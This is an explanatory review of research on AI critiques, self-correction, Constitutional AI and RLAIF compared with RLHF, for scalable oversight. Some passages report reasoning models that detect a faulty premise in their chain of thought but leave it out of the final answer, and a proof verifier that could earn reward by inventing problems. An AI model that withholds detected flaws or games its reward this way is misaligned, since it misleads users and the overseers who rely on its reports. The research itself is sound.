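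The gap matters because raters may keep approving answers with flaws that the model can detect but not explain. Saunders and colleagues saw a hint of this when they used critiques to choose among more summaries. The best of four was consistently better than the best of two, but the best of eight may have been worse than the best of four. The results were noisy, but we would expect this pattern if a wider search finds bad summaries that the critic cannot fault. The gains from selecting summaries this way did not appear to grow with model size.

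### Does checking pull ahead of answering?

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Each model answered every question 128 times and scored each answer once. The researchers then discarded the low-scoring answers and measured how much more accurate the remaining ones were, an increase they call the generation-verification gap. The gap measures only how well a model detects its wrong answers, because nobody has to understand or use the model's reasons.

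A model that is nearly always right can't gain much from discarding answers, so they also calculated a relative gap for each question and averaged it:

relative gap = (accuracy of kept answers − accuracy of all answers) / (1 − accuracy of all answers)

Suppose a small model gets a question right 40% of the time, and discarding answers raises this to 46%. The gain is 6 of the 60 points available, a relative gap of 10%. If a large model goes from 90% to 93%, it gains only 3 points, but only 10 were available, so its relative gap is 30%.

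The relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute within each model family on two sets of maths problems, at least when the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in compute raises the relative gap by roughly the same amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and it was zero or negative for the smallest models with nearly every method of checking.

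The relative gap bears directly on whether critiques improve faster than answers become harder to criticise, because the checker and the answers change together. On these problems, larger Qwen, Llama and Yi models removed a greater share of their own remaining error. These models dated from 2024 or earlier and had not been trained to follow instructions. Results were noisier in a smaller test with instruction-trained models.

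Song and colleagues also varied the sizes of the checker and the answering model separately. The gap grew with a larger checker and shrank with a larger answering model. They attribute the smaller gap to errors that are harder to detect, but part of the reason may be that a more accurate model leaves less room for improvement.

The benefit of checking also depends on the subject. On trivia questions, discarding answers changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size, even though the largest Qwen-2 model got 41% of the questions right. Song and colleagues argue that a model either has learned a fact or has not, so checking adds little. On small sudoku puzzles, checking a solution only means looking for repeated numbers, but even that can be beyond a small model's ability. Only the largest models improved, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 going from about 9% to 26%.

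Despite the result for trivia, models can sometimes recognise facts they cannot recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained two sizes of model from each of four open families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could supply the answer themselves. This gap usually closed with more training, and it closed sooner in larger models.

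Davidson and colleagues found the same sequence in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. They asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers since 2002, some of which are much better covered on the web than others. The models could neither recall nor check the most obscure facts, could check but not recall some better-documented ones, and could both recall and check the best-documented. Models are therefore better at checking than at recalling only for facts they have partly learned.

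These researchers supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas Song and colleagues had each model check its own. A model already treats its own wrong answers as plausible, which probably explains part of the difference. Song and colleagues' result is more relevant to self-critique.

Davidson and colleagues also replaced an invented fact with a new version and continued training. The models then gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. A critic in this state would give up-to-date answers itself but not object to an outdated one.

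### Benchmarks of critique ability

Most benchmarks give every critic the same answers to examine, so they measure only absolute improvement.

Early benchmarks compared sizes within a model family. Luo and colleagues built CriticBench from about 3,000 answers to maths, coding and general-knowledge questions, and tested Google's PaLM-2 models among others. Only large models did noticeably better than guessing, and even the best had trouble critiquing their own answers. Models were also less accurate critics when they were uncertain about the question. *CriticEval* (2024) reports that critique ability rose steadily with the number of parameters in every model series it covers. These scores are now out of date, but comparisons within a family are still the best evidence about size, because models from different companies also differ in data and training.

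Several later benchmarks compare released models. In *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues asked models to find the earliest wrong step in 3,400 solutions to maths problems, or state that there was none. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was about as good as GPT-4o but worse than OpenAI's o1-mini, which specialised in reasoning. This ranking dates from late 2024 and doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it suggests that training a model to reason can also make it a better critic.

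The solutions themselves show more about how flaws become harder to find. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a wrong step rose from 3.5% on primary-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad-level set. A critic that only compares final answers would miss all of these errors. Experts with doctoral-level training in maths also disagreed more on harder problems, even when they had a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases where a flaw is hardest to locate, and these may become more common as policies improve.

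A critique can also name the wrong step without explaining the error. *RealCritic* (2025) therefore grades a critique by whether the corrected solution that follows from it is right. It compares models such as Llama 3.1 70B and o1-mini on eight maths and multiple-choice tasks. However, a capable model could reach the right solution by solving the problem again, with little help from its critique.

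A comparison in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) appears to show that even weak models are good critics. Eight models answered between 16% and 99% of the questions correctly, but their verdicts on answers agreed with those of a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, in 88% to 96% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, answered 15.7% correctly and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.3% of its critiques.

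If that held generally, critics would hardly need to improve to supervise stronger models. But agreement, like accuracy, can be high just because most answers are correct and the critic rarely objects. The referee is also a language model, so an error that both models overlook counts as agreement. Luo and colleagues made their test harder by including a correct and an incorrect answer for each question, and by choosing wrong answers that models often gave. Their results were near chance, far below the 95%, which suggests that the choice of answers can matter as much as the choice of critic.

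Little of this work covers subjects without an answer key. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* compares models' ratings of critiques of philosophical arguments with people's ratings. Newer models typically did better than older ones from the same company, and more expensive models typically did better than cheaper ones of the same generation. For example, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus did better than Claude Sonnet. The researchers had worried that safety training might make models less willing to question accepted ideas. These comparisons are between products, which may differ in more than scale. They also test whether a model recognises a good critique, which may be easier than writing one.

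### When reasoning models notice a flaw but don't mention it

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before their final answer, so researchers can also use them to compare what a model detects with what it reports. *RPCBench* (2026) does this with requests for recommendations that rest on a faulty premise. The seven reasoning models tested identified the faulty premise in their reasoning in about 24,600 responses, but in 27% of these, the final answer did not point it out.

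This differs from the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured, because here the model had already put the problem into words and the difficulty was including it in the answer. Longer reasoning was associated with better detection but not with better critiques, which were most successful when the reasoning was of moderate length. More computation may therefore help a model notice a problem without making it more likely to tell the user.

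Models may also correct errors without mentioning them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and lets it continue. The models often reached the correct final answer without commenting on the error, which the researchers attribute to a "hidden critique ability". A correct answer alone doesn't show that the model detected the error, since it may have solved the problem again by another route. But if the model did detect the error, a rater relying on written critiques wouldn't know.

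## Can a model improve its own answers by criticising them?

Language models can usually make an answer less harmful by criticising and revising it. They have more trouble correcting their own reasoning, because a second attempt can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Training makes models better at self-correction, but the successful methods relied on answer keys or experts' grades. Even where revision helps, the written critique may not be the reason. In two early experiments, large models did about as well when told to improve the answer without critiquing it first.

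### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used self-critique to produce training data. They worked at Anthropic and wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label any answers as harmful. They started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. The first stage of their method runs as follows:

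1. The researchers give the model a request designed to elicit a harmful answer, and the model answers it.
2. They draw one of 16 written principles at random and ask the model to criticise its answer under that principle.
3. They ask the model to rewrite the answer to fix the problem.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, drawing a new principle each time, until they have four revisions.
5. They fine-tune a pretrained model to give the revised answers in response to the original requests.

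"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" gives an example in which a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends a nonexistent app. When asked how this answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, the model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. It then revises the answer, removing the app and advising against the idea for those reasons. Only the request and the revised answer from this exchange go into the fine-tuning data, so the new model learns to give the better answer straight away.

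Bai and colleagues did this for about 183,000 requests. People had written about 42,000 of them, and a model generated the rest. To preserve helpfulness, they also fine-tuned the model on the original model's answers to about 135,000 ordinary requests. The second stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, started from this fine-tuned model.

Raters found the fine-tuned model less harmful than the one trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained by RLHF on people's judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Critique and revision alone therefore did not replace human labels for harm. The fine-tuned model was also less helpful than either of the others.

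### Does the critique matter, or only the revision?

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of repeated revision by scoring the answers with reward models trained on people's choices. Harmlessness rose with each of the four revisions, while helpfulness fell. The researchers also read the answers and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and later ones changed little. They warned that the reward models' scores become less reliable at high values, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

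Models of several sizes also revised their answers directly, without writing a critique first. In small models, revisions that followed a critique generally scored as more harmless than direct ones. In large models, they scored only very slightly better.

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques. In a published example about stealing from a grocery store, the model had already written in an early revision that theft is illegal and suggested food banks. Its next critique was that the answer should mention that theft is illegal. The one after that was that talk of the law may be too intense for young children, although the user never mentioned children. Despite such mistakes, the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

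This makes sense if the large model was mainly following the revision instruction, which was already to remove harmful, unethical or illegal content. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect and help it find subtler harms, but they did not measure either benefit.

Saunders and colleagues made a similar comparison on summaries. Each model revised its own summary, either directly or after writing a critique, and then kept whichever version it considered less likely to contain a flaw. Large models' summaries improved with both methods, while small models gained little or nothing. When small models had to use their revisions, those based on critiques were especially bad.

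For large models, critiques led to better summaries than direct revision only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. This takes more computation than a single direct revision. When the model instead used the extra computation to write eight direct revisions and kept the best, the summaries seemed better still, although the results were noisy.

The results of the two experiments appear to conflict for small models, which benefited from critiques in one and could not use them in the other. The difference in tasks probably explains part of this. A model can often remove harm by declining the request, but to repair a summary it may have to find a missing fact in a long text. The experiments also used different measures and different models, so a "small" model in one may have been more capable than a "small" model in the other.

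More recent results on maths resemble Anthropic's. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compares repeated revision with and without a written critique. The critique helped Qwen2.5-1.5B most, raising its score on the MATH500 problem set from 55.6% to 58.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made smaller gains on several benchmarks, for example from 44.9% to 47.2% on olympiad problems. The larger model was also specialised for maths, so size may not be the reason it gained less. Some of the other gains come from very few questions. For example, the smaller model's rise from 0% to 6.67% on a 30-problem contest means two more correct answers.

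### A replication with a small model

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Xue Zhang (2025) tried both stages of Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, an open model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's largest. The model criticised and revised its answers to about 11,000 harmful questions, and Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revisions. GPT-4o then chose the less harmful answer from each of about 6,000 pairs, and Zhang trained the model further on 5,000 of these choices.

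On a set of harmful requests, the share that got a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%, a relative reduction of 41%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations marked out of ten, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, or about 10%. Most of this drop came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28. Zhang suggests that the model had become more likely to refuse toxic questions, but this probably explains little of the drop, because MT-Bench consists of ordinary requests on subjects such as writing, maths and coding.

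A fault in the trained model may explain more. It sometimes repeated polite closing lines such as "Have a great day!" over and over. Zhang calls this model collapse, a term for the deterioration of models trained on generated text, and attributes it to revisions that contained repeated emojis. Zhang did not test this explanation by removing the emojis and retraining the model.

Zhang concludes that small models struggle to improve themselves in this way and that larger ones do not. The experiment included only one size of model, so it did not test whether size makes the difference. Besides being larger, Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model had different pretraining, far more revisions to learn from and a different reinforcement learning algorithm. A proper test would apply the same procedure to a larger Llama model.

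Anthropic's model had a milder problem. With too much reinforcement learning, it added stock phrases, such as telling users they were valued, to most of its answers to harmful requests. It is unclear how much self-critique contributed to Llama's gain in harmlessness, because Zhang reports results only after both training stages and GPT-4o supplied the preferences for the second.

### Why self-correction often fails on reasoning

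A model usually recognises an insult or dangerous advice when asked to look for it, but a mistake in reasoning may look as convincing on a second reading as on the first. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this objection to earlier reports of successful self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, then review the answer and answer again up to twice. In one version of the test, the researchers used an answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

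| Model and task | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised twice, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the answer key, accuracy can only rise, because the model revises only its wrong answers. The common-sense questions have five options, so even guessing would help. If GPT-3.5 tried two of the four remaining options at random on each question it got wrong, it would find the right answer half the time, raising its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. That is close to the 89.7% in the table, so the gain is weak evidence that the model understood its mistakes.

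Without the answer key, accuracy fell for every model on both tasks. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models being unable to judge whether their reasoning is correct. Asking a model to look for problems can also push it towards a different answer even when its first was right. The accuracy of Llama-2, an older open model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on school maths. Two other wordings of the request gave 30.5% and 41.5%, and no wording they tried raised accuracy. GPT-4 changed its answers less often than GPT-3.5, which suggests that self-criticism lowers accuracy less in stronger models. However, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions per task, so differences of a point or two mean little.

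These results are compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that larger models could raise their accuracy on maths by discarding answers they had given low scores. Those models had many answers to choose from, whereas a model correcting itself has to decide whether to abandon its only answer and then produce a better one.

Huang and colleagues limited their claim to reasoning. They accepted that self-correction can improve an answer's style or safety, because models are better at assessing those qualities.

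### Why accurate models have less to gain

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Tianzhu Zhang, 2026) reports a broader test of 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on school maths and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. So self-correction without outside feedback is unreliable, though it does not always fail.

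The result depends on how often a model repairs wrong answers (the recovery rate) and how often it spoils right ones (the harm rate):

change in accuracy = (1 − first accuracy) × recovery rate − first accuracy × harm rate

Suppose a model corrects 20% of its wrong answers when it revises them, but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. If it was right half the time at first, it gains 10 percentage points and loses 2.5, so revision helps. If it was right 90% of the time, it gains 2 points and loses 4.5, so revision hurts. At 90% accuracy, the share of wrong answers it corrects has to be at least nine times the share of right answers it makes wrong to avoid a loss. This ratio rises with initial accuracy, so a model whose first answers improve also has to become a more careful critic to keep revision from hurting.

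Phi-4-reasoning-plus did slightly worse on a set of 1,319 school maths problems after revising its answers. It answered 1,220 correctly at first. Revision corrected 27 of the 99 wrong answers (27%) and made 31 of the right ones wrong (2.5%). The score fell despite the higher correction rate because the model started with far more right answers than wrong ones. About half of its first attempts hit a limit on reasoning length, so the result may differ if the model has room to finish.

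At the other extreme, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on the same problems. This model normally scores far higher than 17.4% on them, so much of the gain may have come from finishing or reformatting poor first answers rather than correcting the reasoning.

Revising only when the first answer looks doubtful might help. Zhang trained a program to decide when to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on questions about passages, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the program selected raised it to 86.0%. For some other models, the program blocked useful revisions and did worse than always revising. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the records are not enough to confirm that every test used data separate from the training data.

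### Training models to correct themselves

Prompting may fail because models have rarely practised correcting their own mistakes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach this skill to Google's Gemini models. They first trained a model to imitate examples of successful corrections, but this worked poorly. The model often learned to leave its answer unchanged. It also learned to fix the mistakes in the examples without getting better at fixing the different mistakes it made after training.

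Their method, SCoRe, therefore has the model practise on its own attempts. In the first stage, training improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. This stops the model from putting all its effort into the first attempt and repeating it. In the second stage, training improves both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

reward for second attempt = r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

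Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. If α is 2, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for repeating a right one, and −2 for changing a right one to a wrong one.

On a set of maths problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training, its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.4% between the two attempts. Most of the change came from the model turning fewer right answers into wrong ones. The share of all problems on which it did this fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On programming problems, corrections contributed more, and the trained Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts.

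This experiment shows that models can learn to correct their reasoning, but the training relied on outside information. Kumar and colleagues used answer keys and program tests throughout training and removed them only for the final evaluation. They also told the model to fix any error and rewrite the solution, but did not require it to write a critique, so the experiment does not show that critiques help models revise.

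### Learning to find flaws in proofs

The strongest case for written self-critique comes from mathematical proofs, where checking the final answer is not enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model could repair flaws once the verifier had identified them, so Shao and colleagues trained it to find them itself.

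The researchers first trained a verifier, a model that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But it could still earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the problems. The researchers then trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. After they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores.

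The model that writes proofs then had to assess each one it produced. If the output has the right format, its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-assessment × quality of self-critique

The accuracy term is 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the model's own. If both give a proof 0.5 and the model explains the problems perfectly, the reward is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the model instead gives the same proof 1, accuracy drops to 0.5 and the reward can't exceed 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. The reward is therefore higher for reporting a flaw than for leaving it out, and highest for fixing the flaw first.

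Shao and colleagues let the trained model revise its proofs of olympiad-level problems up to seven times, stopping when it gave its own proof a perfect score. Average proof quality rose substantially with the number of attempts allowed. However, they measured quality with their own verifier, which the model had been trained to score well on, so the measurement isn't independent.

Human experts graded the competition results. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It began with 64 proofs of each problem, wrote 64 analyses of each proof, and revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds. This shows that one model can write, criticise and improve proofs at a very high level, but it is unclear how much of the success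 came from the critiques and how much from trying so many proofs.

The verifier also had to improve as the proofs did, because their flaws became harder to find. Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the problems it reported. They used the resulting grades as new training data, and in the last two rounds of training these grades replaced human grading entirely. They report that the automated grades agreed well with experts' judgments.

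### When a critique adds information

A critique adds information when it draws on something the model did not have when it wrote its first answer. For example, a failed test can reveal an error in code that the model had judged correct. *SAFE* (2026) applies this idea to questions that require several steps of reasoning. A separate verifier checks each step against the supplied evidence and reports any unsupported step to the answering model.

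Critique instructions can also add information missing from the first prompt, but then the critique may be unnecessary. Huang and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words. Self-correction had originally raised the share of words included from 44% to 67%, but the first prompt had not made clear that every word was required, and the model learned this only from the feedback. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, the first attempt included 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. Constitutional AI raises a similar question, because the model is also given the principles describing what the developers want only after it has answered.

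A model that criticises its own answer without new information can draw only on the question, the first answer and its training. The critique may still help, because the extra computation gives the model another chance to catch a mistake. A fair test therefore compares self-critique with other uses of the same amount of computation. When Huang and colleagues had three copies of a model criticise each other's answers over two rounds, accuracy on school maths was 83.0%. A majority vote among nine independent answers, the same number the discussion produced, reached 88.2%.

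Training can make self-correction more effective than a majority vote among independent solutions. Kumar and colleagues tested their trained model with 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote among independent solutions raised its accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, while using half of the solutions as first attempts and the other half as corrections raised it by 10.5 points. The model received no outside feedback during this test, but it had learned from answer keys beforehand.

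Extra computation helps least when the model lacks a fact. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model's own feedback cannot identify information the model never learned. It also reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer, especially in smaller models, and that a separately trained critic can improve reasoning.

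## Does AI feedback train models as well as human feedback, and does a larger AI labeler help?

In experiments at Google, raters liked models trained on AI preferences about as much as models trained on human preferences. Larger AI labelers matched human preferences more often, but models trained with a large labeler did about as well as models trained with a small one. Some of the benefit of AI feedback may come from passing on a stronger model's abilities, which developers can do more simply by training on that model's answers.

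### How an AI preference becomes a reward

In RLAIF, an AI labeler takes over the rater's job of choosing between two answers, and the rest of RLHF can stay the same. Bai and colleagues used the following procedure in the second stage of Constitutional AI, after they had trained the policy on revised answers:

1. The policy writes two answers to a request designed to elicit harm.
2. The researchers build a prompt from the conversation, a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
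3. The labeler reads the prompt. The researchers record the probability it gives to each option as the next word, and rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. The researchers fit a reward model to many such labels and use its scores to train the policy.

Step 3 produces a soft label, which records which answer the labeler favors and how strongly. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used nearly the same method at Google. They also showed the labeler each pair twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the results, because a labeler may favor an answer for its position.

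Suppose the labeler gives 45% to the first answer and 15% to the second, with the remaining 40% on other words. Rescaling gives 75% and 25%. With the order reversed, the same answer gets 65%, so its soft label is the average, 0.7. If the reward model currently scores the two answers 1.0 and 0.6, it predicts a 60% chance that the first is better, and its loss on this pair is

−0.7 × ln(0.6) − 0.3 × ln(0.4) ≈ 0.63

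The loss is lowest when the prediction matches the label, which happens when the first answer leads by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, so training widens the lead from 0.4 towards 0.85. A hard label of 1 would keep pushing the two scores apart, even though the labeler was only 70% sure.

The labeler is then no longer needed, and the reward model alone scores the policy's new answers. If an answer scores 1.0 when the expected score was 0.6, the algorithm makes that answer more likely, in proportion to the 0.4 difference.

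Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. They think this is because the labeler's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. The labeler lost this calibration when it reasoned step by step first. By the end of its reasoning it had usually named an option, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers, and the researchers fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. With a 99% label, the reward model would learn to score the preferred answer about 4.6 points above the other, but with a 60% label it learns a gap of only 0.4.

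### Scoring answers during training

A reward model usually learns from answers written before reinforcement learning begins, so its scores may become less reliable as the policy's answers change. Developers can retrain it on newer answers, but this takes time. Lee and colleagues tried doing without a reward model, a method they call direct RLAIF. The labeler rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers average the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeler gives to each. If the labeler gives 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is

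0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

They then rescale this to lie between −1 and 1, which gives about 0.36 if the rescaling is linear.

A large labeler needs more computation in direct RLAIF than with a reward model, because it has to judge every answer the policy writes during training. With a reward model, it judges each training pair only once, or twice with the order reversed. Lee and colleagues used a small labeler for direct RLAIF to save computation.

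Training on scores instead of choices may also move the policy towards different answers, even with the same labeler. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that scores for two answers disagreed with a direct choice between them in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI labelers.

### AI labels for harmlessness

Before training on AI labels, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the better of two answers. They used 438 pairs that Anthropic's researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An earlier test, on which models already scored well over 90%, supplied 221 of the pairs. The researchers wrote the other 217 to be harder, and most concern subtle kinds of harm. In some, an evasive answer counts as worse than a harmless, helpful one.

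Accuracy rose with model size. Step-by-step reasoning raised it considerably for the larger models, and averaging over five samples of reasoning added a little more. Bai and colleagues also tested reward models trained on several hundred thousand human preference labels. Their largest language model was nearly as accurate as these reward models, and they expected still larger language models to match them. This is good evidence that larger models agree more with Anthropic's researchers about harm, but it doesn't show how a policy trained on the models' choices would behave.

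For training, the researchers combined AI comparisons for harmlessness, one for each harmful request from the first stage, with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, so AI labels replaced human labels only for harm. Raters who talked to the trained models and compared their answers found the policy trained with AI labels more harmless than policies trained by RLHF, including one trained on human labels for both qualities. It was also almost never evasive. Using step-by-step reasoning for the labels made the policy only slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful, although it had clearly improved accuracy on the 438 pairs.

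The comparison with RLHF was not quite fair to human feedback. Bai and colleagues told the raters to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones if both were equally harmless. The people who supplied the human training labels had no such instruction and had probably rewarded evasiveness, so the RLHF policy had learned a standard that the raters no longer applied. The AI labels, by contrast, were based on new principles. The result shows an advantage of AI feedback, since developers can change a principle without collecting new human labels, but it does not show that a model judges harm better than people who have the same instructions.

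### Google's comparison with human feedback

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI feedback more closely. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had PaLM 2 Large, the largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a policy. The policies and reward models were all PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation and giving harmless ones.

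Raters ranked the answers without ties. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning, when it had only been trained to imitate example answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to write longer answers, which raters may prefer for length alone, so the researchers also estimated what the win rates would be if the answers were equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
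|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Raters had no clear preference between models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback on either task. On summaries, correcting for length removes more than half of the advantage over the baseline, about equally for both methods. The correction is imperfect because it relies on a simple statistical model of how length affects preferences. On a fourth dataset, neither method improved meaningfully on the baseline after the correction.

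Raters who judged answers one at a time considered 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. The human labels came from a dataset Anthropic had collected earlier, and its labelers may have applied different standards from Google's raters, which could explain some of RLAIF's lead.

RLAIF did as well as RLHF even though its reward models agreed less with people. On held-out human preferences, reward models trained on AI labels were right 74.2% of the time for summaries, 67.8% for helpfulness and 69.7% for harmlessness, compared with 79.3%, 76.0% and 72.1% for those trained on human labels. The models trained on human labels had an advantage on this test because the same people labeled their training data and the test data. They may have learned those labelers' habits, which did not matter to the raters who judged the final answers.

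The two summarisation policies may also make different mistakes. Lee and colleagues noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age, when the RLAIF policy did not. The RLAIF policy sometimes wrote less fluently. But when raters scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, there was no statistically significant difference between the policies.

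### Does a larger labeler train a better policy?

Lee and colleagues measured how often labelers of three sizes agreed with people about summaries, and trained policies with the smallest and the largest.

| Labeler | Agreement with people | Accuracy of its reward model | Policy preferred to baseline | Policy preferred, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
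| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | not reported | not tested | not tested |
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |

Larger labelers clearly agree with human raters more often. The researchers note that people agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs in this dataset, which would put the largest labeler slightly above human level. But they tested the labelers only on pairs where the original rater was highly confident. These pairs are probably easier, which would inflate the labelers' scores relative to people's.

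There is little sign that the extra agreement produced a better policy. The large labeler's agreement with people was 15 percentage points higher, but the win rate of the policy trained on its labels was only 3 points higher. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) and disappeared when outputs were compared at equal length. This was a single comparison on one task, so a modest advantage remains possible.

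Lee and colleagues averaged each label over both orders of the answers, which may explain why the small labeler did so well. It picked the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the large labeler. If it gives 90% to whichever answer comes second, each answer gets 10% in one order and 90% in the other. The average is 50%, so the reward model learns nothing from that label about which answer is better. The measure of agreement treats a label of 51% like one of 99%, so it counts many of these pairs as mistakes. They do little harm in training, where the reward model learns mostly from pairs on which the labeler favours the same answer in both orders.

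A second experiment seems to show that agreement matters more. Lee and colleagues kept the large labeler but changed its prompt. A short prompt produced 76.1% agreement with people, while detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning produced 78.0%. Raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with the better prompt in 59% of comparisons, or 55% at equal length. So a gain of less than 2 points in agreement apparently helped at least as much as the 15-point gain from a larger labeler.

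Agreement is evidently not all that matters about a label. The reward model trained on labels from the short prompt predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than the one trained on labels from the detailed prompt (77.9% against 74.2%), yet it produced the worse policy. The win rates are also noisy. Labels from the detailed prompt led to a 71% win rate over the baseline in the main experiment but 67% in this one, so differences of 3 or 4 points between separate evaluations mean little.

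More computation did not reliably improve the labels either. When Lee and colleagues averaged over 16 samples of reasoning, agreement fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging over five samples. Lee and colleagues suggest that random sampling produced worse reasoning than always taking the most probable next word.

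How feedback reaches the policy may matter as much as where it comes from. When the small labeler scored summaries directly during training, raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline in 74% of comparisons, or 65% at equal length. They also preferred it to the policy trained with a reward model based on the same labeler's feedback in 60% of comparisons. The researchers did not test direct scoring with the large labeler, so it is unclear whether labeler size would matter more with that method.

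*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also found that the preference dataset that trains a better reward model does not always train a better policy. It compares ways of choosing which pairs of answers to include in a dataset, and trains both a reward model and a policy on each one. One method, DeltaQwen, raised the policy's average score on four benchmarks by 13.7 points but the reward model's accuracy by only 10.0. The original pairs raised the reward model's accuracy by 29.5 points but the policy's average by only 3.7. Much of DeltaQwen's advantage comes from AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, so it may partly reflect that judge's preferences.

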